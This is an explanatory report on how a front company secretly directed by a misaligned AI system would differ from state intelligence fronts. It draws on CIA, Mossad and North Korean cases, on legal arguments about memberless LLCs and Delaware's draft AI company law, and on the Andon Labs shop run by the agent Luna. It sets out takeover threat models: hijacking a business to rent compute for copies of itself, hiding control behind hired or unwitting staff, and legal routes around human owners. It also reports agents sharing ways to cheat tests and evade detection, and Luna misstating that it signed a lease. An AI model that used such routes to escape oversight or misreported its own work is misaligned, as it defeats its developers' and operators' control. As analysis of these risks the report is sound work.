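# How front companies run by AI systems would differ from those run by states

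## What is a front company, and when would one count as run by an AI?

A front company is a business whose public purpose hides who directs it or what it is for. Criminals use fronts to disguise where their money came from. Intelligence services use them to give officers a plausible job, or to obtain services they cannot safely buy in their own name. Some threat scenarios in AI safety involve a front company directed by a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend. Such a system might use the company to gain money, influence or the computing power it needs to run.

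How well that could work depends on how much of state fronts' success comes from advantages only a state has. A state can staff a front with trained officers, issue them identity papers, protect some of them with diplomatic immunity, wait years for results and cover the losses. An AI system starts without these advantages, at least in the form a state has them.

### The vocabulary of fronts

A well-documented front is Studio Six Productions, a Hollywood film company that the CIA created in the winter of 1979–80 so that six American diplomats hiding in Tehran could leave Iran posing as a crew scouting locations. Mendez, the officer in charge, wrote in *A Classic Case of Deception* (1998) that the company took four days to set up, including a weekend, and had offices, telephones and full-page advertisements in the film trade press.

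Financial regulators use the term more narrowly. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a study by FATF and the Egmont Group, two international bodies that work against money laundering, defines a front company as a fully functioning business that disguises illicit financial activity. It distinguishes this from a shell company, which has no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business or employees. The wider definition suits intelligence work better because a spy agency's money may be legal, and the front company hides whose it is. This report uses two other terms as regulators do. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, and a nominee is a person who appears on paper as director or owner on behalf of someone else.

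A proprietary is a company that an intelligence service secretly owns and that does real business. The CIA's largest was Air America, an airline that supported American operations in Southeast Asia, according to the agency's *Air America, Inc* (1989). Most were far smaller. Staff of the Church Committee (1976), the Senate panel that investigated the American intelligence agencies, counted 71 operating proprietaries in mid-1974. One was a travel company in Southeast Asia that started in 1973 with $5,900 and gave cover to an agent targeting the local Communist Party.

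A notional company exists only on paper, to support a cover story. The same staff found that the CIA had about 215 of these, with names and bank accounts but no legal registration. Lawyers or telephone answering services provided their addresses.

Intelligence officers need cover too. Official cover means posing as a diplomat or other government employee. One of the Americans whom Iranian militants held in the Tehran embassy was a CIA officer who had been working there. According to Wikipedia's *Official cover*, a host country that exposes such an officer often just orders the person to leave. Non-official cover means posing as a private person, such as a businessman, without diplomatic status. Time's *NOCs Hard for the CIA* gave Valerie Plame as the best-known American example.

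Backstopping is the work of arranging records, addresses and people so that a cover story survives a check. The glossary to the final report of the US Senate's Church Committee defines it as support that a service prepares "in anticipation of inquiries". It can be slow even for a state. Canada supplied backstopped documents for the six diplomats in Tehran, but the CIA could not get equivalent American ones in time. Mendez and a colleague collected business cards around the US embassy in Ottawa to fill out the American set.

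One more pair of words matters throughout. A witting employee, lawyer or director knows who really directs the company; an unwitting one does not.

### Four arrangements that look alike

An intelligence service could use a language model to write its front company's letters or answer customers, but the company would still be a state front. Officers would choose its aim, the treasury would pay for it, and it would keep every advantage of state backing.

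People also hand ordinary business to AI agents, which are AI models that are connected to tools such as email, a browser or a bank card and can take many steps towards a goal. Krebs on Security (2026) described a developer who told an agent to build him Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that had more than 1.5 million registered agents less than a week later. The project was the developer's and he had asked for it, even if he wrote little of the code.

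Other ventures advertise that an AI is in charge. The developer Justice Conder claims that his project's agent, Manfred, formed its own corporation. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reported this cautiously. Whether or not the claim is true, a named person speaks for Manfred in public, and anyone can find out who built it.

An AI-run front is a front company that a misaligned AI system directs for its own ends, without the consent of its developer or its operator (the person or firm that put the system to work). The company's public purpose hides both the AI's control and the AI's aim.

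An AI-run front differs from the other arrangements in who knows about it and who agreed to it, not in how much of the work is automated. A firm in which software does everything with the owner's approval is not an AI-run front. A firm with forty human employees would be one if their instructions came from an AI system whose developer and operator did not know it was giving them. If a criminal orders an AI agent to set up a sham importer, the front is the criminal's. An honest business can also become an AI-run front without any change in its name, registration or owner. This would happen if a shopkeeper let an agent run a shop and the agent began diverting takings to rent computers for copies of itself.

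An AI that hijacked an existing business would not have to register a new company, which is the step people tend to picture first. The business would already have a bank account, a history and a human signatory. It would also have an owner who looks at the accounts, which a company built for the purpose might not have.

Two existing concepts partly describe an AI-run front company. *Algorithmic Entities*, by the legal scholar LoPucki (2018), describes legal entities with no human controllers. It builds on Shawn Bayern's argument that anyone can give an algorithm the powers of a legal person by putting it in control of a limited liability company. On LoPucki's account, the algorithm can then trade under the company's identity without revealing that it is an algorithm. But an algorithmic entity can also be open about its nature, and the person who set it up may know exactly what it does. METR,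 an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, uses the second concept, "rogue deployment", for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge. That definition requires secrecy from humans but not a company, so an AI-run front would be a rogue deployment that has acquired a business, or the business through which such a deployment deals with outsiders.

### Has one ever existed?

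No confirmed case is on the public record as of October 2026. Some of the ingredients are.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) restates its conclusion that those agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. Starting one is far less than running a company that trades and passes checks. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR also gathered incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44, of which 25 combine overreach with some form of deception.

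The nearest thing to an organised, hidden operation in 2026 involved no business. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for web developers as a message board, and that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks. According to Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed*, researchers counted over 15,000 edits since May, which shared ways to cheat on internal tests and escape detection. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents allegedly made backups through Tor, a browser that hides its user's location. This is fairly persistent coordination and concealment, but the agents were still running on their developer's computers, and neither account mentions a company, a customer or a bank account.

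Evidence about state-run fronts comes from declassified files, Senate inquiries and memoirs, while evidence about AI-run fronts comes from experiments, incidents that resemble one part of the problem, and arguments. The state record is biased because it includes only fronts that someone exposed, closed or declassified, and the Senate committee dropped its chapter on cover at the agencies' request. No AI-run front is known, but this is limited evidence that none exists, since a successful one would also be missing from the record. Without a known case, nobody can yet say how such a company would behave, only which obstacles it would meet.

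### What a state gives its fronts

Each of the five advantages bundles several functions, and an AI might find one function cheap to replace and its neighbour nearly impossible.

A human officer supplies the most: a body, a signature, judgement on the spot, loyalty, and someone who can be punished. When Mendez applied for his Iranian visa in Bonn, he realised inside the consulate that he had left the portfolio supporting his film story in the car. He answered the official's questions in person, in a suitable accent, and had the visa in about fifteen minutes. He had to be there and use his judgement, and a signature could not have replaced either.

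A front company needs loyalty only from people who know its secret, and it can get a lot done through people who don't. FATF and the Egmont Group studied 106 cases of concealed ownership, most of which involved professional intermediaries such as lawyers, accountants and company-service providers. They judged about half of those intermediaries complicit and concluded that a scheme can work without complicity. They added that police in some jurisdictions think complicity is the more likely explanation, so the unwitting share may be smaller than these cases suggest.

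Having someone who can be punished is an advantage because other people rely on it. A bank or a landlord deals with a company partly because a court can hold somebody responsible if the company cheats, and a spy agency trusts its officer partly because it can dismiss or prosecute him. LoPucki called algorithmic entities "impossible to punish" and gave this as a reason to expect them to do best in crime. Honest businesses may also refuse to deal with one for this reason, if they know what it is.

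Official documents tie a name to a person, match a record that a checker can look up, and put a government's authority behind the claim. A government can refuse to lend that authority, as Canada did in part. Its parliament had approved passports for the six diplomats on humanitarian grounds, but its officials refused two more for the CIA's escorts because the exception did not cover intelligence officers. Even without documents, a state can end a check by explaining itself. The CIA kept no commercial books for 31 of its incorporated companies, and the Church Committee's staff noted that in a tax audit the agency would have to brief the auditors.

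Diplomatic protection makes exposure less dangerous for an intelligence officer and gives the service a secure way to move things. The passports and disguises for the Tehran escape travelled in a Canadian diplomatic bag. Diplomatic protection helps a front company much less, because an officer posing as a private businessman has no immunity from arrest.

A state's patience in running front companies is mostly a matter of procedure. That patience gives a company time to build up a history, keeps the aim fixed while the staff changes, and lets an intelligence service hold a capacity in reserve until it needs it. By the mid-1970s, CIA policy was to use few operating proprietaries but preserve the ability to use more, which the agency called its "capability in being". Officials reviewed each company twice a year to decide whether it was still needed. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher equipment,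 is a long-running example. According to Grey Dynamics' *A Guide to Front Organisations' Role in Intelligence Operations*, the CIA secretly owned it from 1970 to 2018, at first with West German intelligence.

Funding starts a company, covers its losses, gives its income a believable source and pays for promises that last decades. Starting a company is cheap. An import-export firm that traded only to provide cover usually needed $25,000 or less, in the dollars of the time. Losses were a steadier expense, because most of the CIA's operating proprietaries needed money from the agency's budget. From 1962 the CIA also ran a group of insurance companies that paid pensions and death benefits to agents whom the government could not pay openly. Those payments bought loyalty as well, so the five advantages are hard to value separately.

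### Three questions for each advantage

We can judge how much an advantage matters by asking what it does, whether state fronts have worked without it, and whether an AI can obtain a substitute and at what cost.

State fronts have sometimes operated without an advantage that might seem decisive. Officers under non-official cover have worked without immunity, and the CIA used 215 notional companies that did not legally exist. An AI's lack of such an advantage therefore cannot by itself rule out an AI-run front. But these state fronts usually lacked one advantage and relied on the others. The officer without immunity still had a government salary and an intelligence service behind him, and the unregistered company had a lawyer who knew about the arrangement and took its calls. Even if fronts have survived the loss of each advantage separately, that would not show that one could survive the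 loss of all five together, which is closer to an AI's position.

Cost, in the third question, includes money, time and the risk of exposure. A person who appears on the company's behalf and signs its documents may notice something and report it. In the cases FATF and the Egmont Group studied, only four intermediaries had identified and reported suspicious activity. This suggests a low risk, but the cases covered only schemes that had got far enough to become case studies, so professionals who turned away a strange client at the start would not appear among them.

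Time described credible non-official cover as extremely expensive for a state to build. Even payroll was difficult for the CIA, because an officer had to appear to earn a businessman's salary while actually receiving, and owing tax on, a government one.

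## Who signs, meets people and keeps the secret?

In a state front, a few people usually know that an intelligence service is behind the company, while many more do ordinary jobs for ordinary pay without knowing. Those who know pass on the service's instructions, sign documents, and meet customers or officials who insist on seeing the person in charge. They also answer awkward questions so that staff such as the bookkeeper don't have to.

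An intelligence service can also put its officers in a real company instead of building one. Dreyfuss reported in *The CIA Crosses Over*, an investigation from about the end of 1994, that roughly 110 CIA officers were working under non-official cover, and that dozens of American firms had let the agency place officers in their foreign offices. They ranged from Fortune 500 corporations to a tiny Texas firm that dealt in spare tractor parts in Latin America. A real company already has a history and customers, but some of its executives then know the secret, and they can get scared. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director of the CIA, told Dreyfuss that the exposure of the telephone company ITT's dealings with the agency in Chile had scared off a lot of corporations.

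Brewster Jennings & Associates was a much thinner cover, and its exposure shows that an officer who represents a front can also lead outsiders to it. Valerie Plame listed the firm as her employer when she donated $1,000 to Al Gore's presidential campaign in 1999, and the donation went into the public election records. After a newspaper columnist named her as a CIA officer in 2003, reporters looked her up and found the firm, and officials confirmed to the Washington Post that it was a CIA front.

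### The companies behind the Hezbollah pagers

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria, most of them belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Lebanese authorities counted at least 37 dead and about 3,000 wounded over the two days.

The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Its founder said that BAC Consulting, a company in Budapest, had made them under licence. The Hungarian government said that BAC was a trading intermediary with one registered manager and no factory in the country. Three intelligence officers briefed on the operation then told The New York Times that BAC was an Israeli front and that Israeli officers had created at least two more shell companies to hide their role. BAC had also supplied ordinary pagers to ordinary clients.

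Officers of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, knew what the business was for, but the person who sold the pagers apparently did not. According to the Washington Post's account of October 2024, Hezbollah received the offer from a woman it trusted, a former Middle East sales representative for Gold Apollo who had her own company and a licence to sell the brand. She explained to the buyers the advantages of a bulky model with a large battery, and did not know that the Mossad was overseeing its assembly in Israel. Two retired Mossad officers gave much the same account to the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that December, and said Gold Apollo had not known either. BAC's chief executive told NBC News that she was only an intermediary, and it is still unclear how much more she knew.

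So the people who knew about the operation built the devices, set up the companies and wrote the story, while the woman who did the selling did not know. Her ignorance helped, because she could recommend the product sincerely and Hezbollah would have learned nothing by questioning her. But she had earned Hezbollah's trust over years of real trade, and somebody had to see the value of that trust and recruit her on a convincing pretext.

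This account comes largely from the side that ran the operation, and it makes that side look good. The front's task was also easy in one respect, because it had to keep its secret only until the explosions. Reporters were at BAC's registered address within a day or so, but by then secrecy no longer mattered.

### North Korea's hired Americans

North Korea's operation has thousands of skilled workers but almost no officers in their employers' countries. Its programmers, who live mostly in China and Russia, take remote jobs at Western companies under other people's identities and hand most of the pay to their government. Closer to home, the state can install its own managers. In 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Yanbian Silverstar, an IT company in China that it described as nominally Chinese but controlled by North Koreans. In the United States, the programmers have to pay local people for help.

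Christina Chapman, of Arizona, is the best-documented helper. Someone approached her on LinkedIn in 2020 and asked her to be the American face of a company. Employers posted laptops to her house, believing their new hire lived there, and she kept them running so the programmers abroad could work on them. She also handled their payroll cheques. The US Justice Department said the scheme placed workers at 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. In one message prosecutors quoted, she told the programmers that she could go to federal prison for falsifying federal documents. She later pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

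Two other helpers, whose guilty pleas the Justice Department announced in November 2025, took drug tests in place of the workers abroad. One, a soldier at the time, made about $51,000 from the scheme, and the other made less than $5,000.

Unlike the pager saleswoman, these helpers knew they were lying to employers, whether or not they knew who they were lying for. Money kept them quiet until the FBI came. An AI-run front would start out closer to North Korea's position than to Israel's, good at desk work but with no physical presence in the country where it trades. It would be at a further disadvantage because a North Korean programmer can show his own face on a video call, and his government has a hold over him, often through family at home.

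### How an AI agent hired its staff

No AI system is known to have staffed a secret company, but one has staffed a company that operates openly. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026 and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the lab gave Luna $100,000, internet access and a company card, and told it to open a store and turn a profit.

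Staff at Andon Labs opened the bank and email accounts and still approve large purchases, according to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* A person had to sign the three-year lease because some of the paperwork required a handwritten signature and a notary. Luna, the AI running the store, nonetheless told NBC News by email that it had handled the lease signing, among other things.

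Luna wrote the advert for a store associate, set the pay and posted the job on the recruitment site Indeed. More than 100 people applied, by Luna's count. It turned down students who had no retail experience, including some the lab's founders thought would be a good fit because they knew about AI. It interviewed about 20 people in video calls of 5 to 15 minutes, with its own camera off. Saporiti reported in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* that Luna did most of the talking and offered the job to half the candidates. Two people were working there when the shop opened, and Luna had hired a third by the summer.

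Luna did not volunteer that it was an AI. When an Andon Labs staff member asked why, it answered that saying so would confuse candidates and probably deter good ones before they had read the job description. It did tell people who asked. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Good Morning America quoted Andon Labs as saying that Luna disclosed its identity "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it".

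Suppliers had the same experience. The painter Luna chose for the shop's mural did not know at first that the client was software, and told NBC News that the job felt "a bit like a scam" until the painter confronted Luna. The painter finished the mural anyway. A shop worker who knew that his boss was software called the arrangement disgusting but said he stayed because he needed the job, according to Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian report that drew on Time magazine.

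These people kept working after they found out, which suggests that workers will tolerate a good deal for ordinary wages. But they had learned that they were part of a legal, publicised experiment. Andon Labs formally employs everyone in the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. A worker who discovered that there was no such employer behind the agent would have to decide whether to stay without those guarantees.

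Luna also had trouble keeping its story consistent. In a phone call with NBC News before the opening, it explained why it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, then emailed a few minutes later to say that the shop sells no tea. It also offered to visit an art vendor's studio in person. The phone calls ran on a cheap, fast voice model that Andon Labs found much less reliable than Luna's text system, and the lab switched to communicating with Luna only in writing. The calls are therefore weak evidence about what the best systems could do by October 2026. The fault still matters for a front company, because a cover story fails when someone compares two conflicting versions of it.

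### The dismissal

One of Luna's employees came late to 17 of 23 shifts. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, under the handbook Luna had written for the shop, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and more lateness after that could mean fewer hours or dismissal. But a model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, and the handbook had dropped out of it. Luna excused each late arrival as it came and logged only six of the 17, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site. One Sunday the employee, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. On another day the employee promised to be in by 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem because the hour was always quiet, and the employee clocked in at 11:08.

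This went on for months before Andon Labs stepped in. A staff member told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning, because the file held no earlier formal step. The staff member then said that people from the lab had already had several formal conversations with the employee in person, and asked Luna to consider whether the shop was really the right place for this worker. Lukas Petersson, the lab's co-founder, later admitted that this was a leading question.

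Luna reviewed the employee's record and found, besides the lateness, unanswered messages, unfinished work and $23 of snacks on the company card. It recommended letting the employee go. According to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Andon Labs' own report, Luna also advised the lab to hold a short, respectful conversation face to face, because the employee was not at ease with technology. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

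On 14 August 2026 the lab announced the dismissal, which it said was the first it knew of by an AI boss. In the same post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), it conceded that it had needed to remind Luna to act. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* gave a more flattering account, in which Luna had spent months issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training. This contradicts the logs quoted by Mint, in which Luna wrote that there was "no prior formal step on file".

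Andon Labs replayed the dismissal on seven leading models. According to its announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, most models would have done the same as Luna, which was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. This is a one-line summary from the lab that ran the test, and it concerns only the recommendation to dismiss, which Luna reached quickly once somebody asked. Luna's weakness was that it made no such recommendation in the months before anyone asked.

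The models were similarly lenient in other replays. Luna had agreed to let an employee who was saving for a car work every day for a month. This would have broken the local limit on consecutive working days, and the lab had to stop it. In 21 replays of that request, the models refused about two-thirds of the time, but out of concern for the worker's fatigue rather than because of the law. Luna had also viewed an applicant favourably even though he had missed his first interview and his CV ran more than 15 jobs together in one block of text. When the lab replayed that assessment, all 21 runs recommended hiring him. In July, when the Claude Fable 5 model was running Luna, an employee said they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue".

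Luna could be firm when it saw a problem itself. An employee it had recommended dismissing messaged to say they were popping out, and Luna told them to come straight back because they were the only person on duty. The front-door camera showed the shop empty, with the door open and the sign lit. Luna could watch the shop and send messages, but it could not staff the till.

A lax boss would not necessarily ruin a front. Plenty of honest shops have one, and one of Luna's staff told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had. It is more telling that Luna based its decision on in-person conversations it learned of only because someone who was there passed them on. An AI-run front would have no lab staff to do that.

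### The café, and people by the errand

Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm in the same way, under an agent called Mona. Farrant reported in *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* that Mona applied for the permits, advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed by phone and chose the baristas. It offered one candidate more pay than they had asked for, and agreed to raises for others who emailed before starting work. Luna and Mona together approved all 26 requests for leave they received, one of which closed the San Francisco shop for a day. One barista told Farrant that Mona was a better boss than he had had at other cafés.

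*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the café also passed a check by Sweden's labour authorities. The check tested whether a business run by an agent can satisfy an inspector, but it gives little evidence about concealment, because the café had a known company behind it and nothing to hide.

An agent does not have to hire anyone permanently. Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions over the phone and paid them when they had finished, and Blooloop reported that Luna used gig workers to build the shop. Some companies now make this kind of help easier to order. According to Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site relaying a CNBC report, the AI assistant makers Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo pass a task to a person when their software cannot do it reliably. A Dazzle assistant helping with home repairs mixed up two kinds of glass and was working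 out whether a tabletop would fit a broken window when a human worker noticed. Duckbill also lets outside developers connect their own software to its network of human workers, who receive the job in small pieces.

Dividing the work into small tasks helps keep the secret, since someone who makes one phone call learns little about the company behind it. But the services are built for customers with nothing to hide. Dazzle and Duckbill say they vet their workers, and a worker who gets an odd request can mention it to the firm that assigned it.

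### Would hired people be enough?

A company can pay people to do physical work, speak for it and sign documents. Luna paid for the first two openly and cheaply, and North Korea has secretly paid for all three. It is harder to hire someone who will meet an investigator in person and protect the company.

An intelligence officer has reasons to keep a front company's secret that a hired helper lacks. CIA officers sign a secrecy agreement that binds them after they leave. When Frank Snepp, a former officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review, the Supreme Court in 1980 let the government take his earnings from it. An officer also has a salary, a pension and colleagues to lose. An AI-run front could ask its staff to sign confidentiality agreements too, but it could hardly risk enforcing one, because it would have to go to court as the injured party and answer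 questions about itself.

Defenders of the hired-help view can answer that people with no such ties do most of the work for state fronts. The pager saleswoman had sworn no oath to the Mossad, and FATF and the Egmont Group thought that only about half of the intermediaries in their cases were complicit.

Officers can also be undependable despite their oath. Philip Agee left the CIA and published the names of its officers. Dreyfuss's sources described frequent embezzlement among officers under non-official cover, who handled large sums with little oversight. They also described an officer in Tokyo who invented intelligence reports to please his contact at the embassy. Many of these sources had left the programme angry and may have exaggerated its problems, but the collapse of the Tokyo network in 1988 is hard to dismiss as exaggeration. Embassy officers took taxis to secret meetings while Japanese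 security officers kept notes. The CIA's radio equipment was Japanese-made, and the Japanese knew how it worked. After the agency ignored a polite hint, Japanese officers ransacked the homes and offices of several of the supposed businessmen. The CIA pulled out at least ten people, one of whom had been in place for 15 years.

In Tokyo, the officers' contacts with the embassy gave them away without anyone having to defect. An AI-run front would have no embassy to visit. It might also have nobody who knew its secret, in which case nobody could betray it as Agee betrayed the CIA. In this respect an AI could keep its secret better than a state can.

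Staff who don't know they work for a front become a weakness when somebody asks questions. A manager who knows can invent an explanation, but one who doesn't can only tell the truth, which in an AI-run front would include the fact that nobody on the staff had ever met the owner. The pager saleswoman could honestly describe a plausible business, while a shop assistant in an AI-run front might honestly reveal that the owner was missing. How much this matters depends on how often anyone asks, and in the FATF and Egmont cases very few intermediaries reported anything. People who knowingly chose to help an AI could lie for it, but wages alone are unlikely to attract them.

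Fear might partly replace loyalty in keeping people quiet. The painter of Andon Market's mural asked NBC News for anonymity, thinking Luna might be able to retaliate, but still talked to the reporters.

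## Can an AI own or control a company in law?

An AI system cannot legally employ people. The staff of Andon Market take instructions from Luna, an AI system, but they work for Andon Labs, a company that a court can order to pay their wages.

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, make a binding contract or sue. A company can do all three, and it keeps these powers when its managers change. Outsiders are used to dealing with companies whose owners they have never met, which would help an AI system conceal its role.

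An AI can influence a company under existing law. An owner can agree to follow a program's recommendations, and *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) points out that an ordinary contract can let an algorithm direct part of a company's business. It is much less clear whether the law would keep enforcing the algorithm's decisions if no human owner remained.

### Bayern's company with no members

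Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that many American states already allow an AI to own or control a company. He relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members. An LLC runs largely on a private contract, the operating agreement, and state law gives the founders wide freedom to set its terms.

In Bayern's route, a founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as a particular software system decides, then transfers to the company any hardware the system runs on and any intellectual property in it. Finally, the founder withdraws. The company then has no members, and its operating agreement gives legal force to the software's output.

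Bayern claims only a limited legal personhood for the result: the power to contract, hold property, sue and be sued, without constitutional rights. A simple program that brokers cloud computing might be enough, provided it had some way to hire a lawyer, because a defendant who never answers a lawsuit loses by default. He suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer in advance. The company would still have to obey regulators, and a state could still try to dissolve it.

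The fourth step has drawn most of the criticism. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left. He thinks that even if a statute's wording permits this, legislators plainly assumed that a company would have members, and a judge would block the manoeuvre as judges block other technical abuses. Under the uniform act that a number of states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, so a lot depends on whether the founder's agreement can override that rule.

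Bayern answers that the one-person company once looked like a loophole too. A legal writer in 1938 could find almost no authority for it in the statutes, but it is now common. More practically, he argues that the founder doesn't need a memberless company. The founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then leave both, so that each formally has a member but neither has a human one. American corporation statutes stop companies from using such a loop to vote their own shares, but Bayern finds no such ban in the typical LLC statute. Alternatively, the agreement could require so many consents for any change that the members could never overrule the software. By Bayern's account, Scherer appears to accept that private parties could make such arrangements work in practice.

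Bayern's approach also needs only one state to allow it. American states usually apply the law of the state where a company is registered to its internal affairs, so courts in other states would probably accept what that state had allowed.

No court appears to have ruled on the question. Scherer is probably right that a judge would look for a way to shut down a company from which all humans had been deliberately removed, especially if it had hurt someone. But someone would first have to bring a case, and few people sue a company that pays its bills.

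The bigger difficulty for an AI-run front is getting a founder. Bayern's scheme starts with a human who signs the papers and deliberately hands over control. A misaligned AI acting without its operator's knowledge would have to find someone willing to do this or deceive someone into doing it.

### LoPucki's case that crime would benefit most

LoPucki accepted Bayern's reading of the statutes and was alarmed by it. Once an algorithm controls one company, it could form others and put other algorithms in charge of them. Bayern had compared legal personhood to fire, which anyone who has it can pass on.

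LoPucki blamed four features of company law. Algorithms can lawfully have sole control of most kinds of company in most countries, not just American LLCs. Companies can move quickly and cheaply from one legal regime to another. Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register. American states also compete for registrations, so a state that tightened its rules could expect to lose companies to states that had not.

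Congress tried to reduce the secrecy in 2021 by requiring companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so LoPucki's complaint still largely applies to them.

He expects such companies to do best in crime, where they have a comparative advantage, because having nobody to arrest helps a criminal business far more than an honest one. An algorithm could also copy itself and sacrifice a copy without regret.

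The argument holds for the controller but doesn't cover the staff. LoPucki himself expected these businesses to contract with humans for physical work, and those humans can go to prison. The FBI shut down Christina Chapman's laptop farm in Arizona without having to reach the programmers in China. Whether the law could punish the AI itself is a separate problem.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some US states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, along with personhood for animals and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI.

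These statutes may not answer Bayern's argument, because it does not depend on a state treating software as a person. The company is the legal person, and its contract refers to the software much as a contract might refer to a published interest rate. A court in one of these states could still decide that enforcing the arrangement amounts to recognising the AI as a person, but it would have to stretch the statute's text to do so.

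In 2025, Ohio Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced a bill that would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or managers. The second ban would directly restrict AI control of companies.

### The Manfred claim

Ohio is also where Justice Conder's agent Manfred is supposed to have formed its company. Conder's project, ClawBank, said in May 2026 that the agent also obtained a US tax number and a bank account for the company. Reports conflict on whether a human signed anything. The company's filing with Ohio's Secretary of State would largely settle this, because it should name whoever formed the company. Unless someone produces it, the claim that no human took part is unproven.

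The Internal Revenue Service requires an applicant for this kind of tax number to name a "responsible party", who must be a human being unless the applicant is a government body. If Manfred's company has a valid number, a person's name is presumably on the application, even if software filled in the form.

Firms that sell this kind of automation still give a person much the same role. doola (2026), a company that registers businesses for entrepreneurs, announced a service in which an AI assistant collects the details for a Wyoming LLC in conversation and the founder follows a link to complete the purchase. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* describes what Bank of Bots, an American start-up, called the first loan to an AI agent. The agent applied, signed with its own cryptographic key and received the money, but its human operator had passed the identity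 check.

Both descriptions originate with the companies, which had every reason to play up the machine's independence. Even so, each of them mentions a human.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware may go further than any of these. Nearly 2.3 million businesses have their legal home there, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). A state subcommittee has drafted legislation, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), dated 2 June 2026, that would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AIC could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name while an AI agent ran it.

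An AIC would have exactly one member, who puts up the money. If it lost that member, it would have to wind up its affairs, so Bayern's fourth step, in which the sole member withdraws, would end the company. One AIC also could not be the member of another.

An AIC's member need not be human. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the member as "a person or an entity", and the draft's general definition allows either. But AICs would at first exist only inside a supervised trial open to entities formed under Delaware law, not to individuals, so every AIC in the trial would have another company behind it. Humans would serve as that company's representative and as its contact with the state. The representative would have to accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts, which makes that person easy to reach, but nothing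 in the draft makes the representative liable for the AIC's debts.

An AIC would face stricter capital rules than an ordinary LLC. Its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it would have to hold at least that minimum in cash. The member would have to make up any shortfall, and creditors could sue to enforce this.

The AI manager would have to keep a signed record of every action it took. The company's name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it. The company could trade only with other organisations, not individual consumers, and could not do banking. Before dealing with other organisations, the company would have to tell them who was behind it, when the trial would end and where to complain.

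Officials could suspend the trial immediately and order the company dissolved if they had reasonable grounds to think that the member was breaking the law or that the business had gone beyond its approved purpose. Each applicant would have to swear that it could shut down its AI agent. The programme would last 30 months, and no single test could run longer than 24 months.

On 19 November 2026, Quinn reported that the proposal was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it. Krista Griffith, a state representative who sits on the subcommittee, had said in late October that the wider AI Commission still had questions and had not sent the draft to the governor or the legislature, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The legislature returns in January 2027.

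### The argument over the liability shield

Under the draft, a member whose AIC has enough capital is not liable for what the AIC does, unless the member used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or knew or should have known that it was acting outside its stated purpose.

If an honest member's AI agent cheated other businesses in the ordinary course of its approved work and hid this from the member, the victims could claim against the AIC's own assets but would probably get nothing from the member. The draft protects the member best in this case, where the AI is misaligned.

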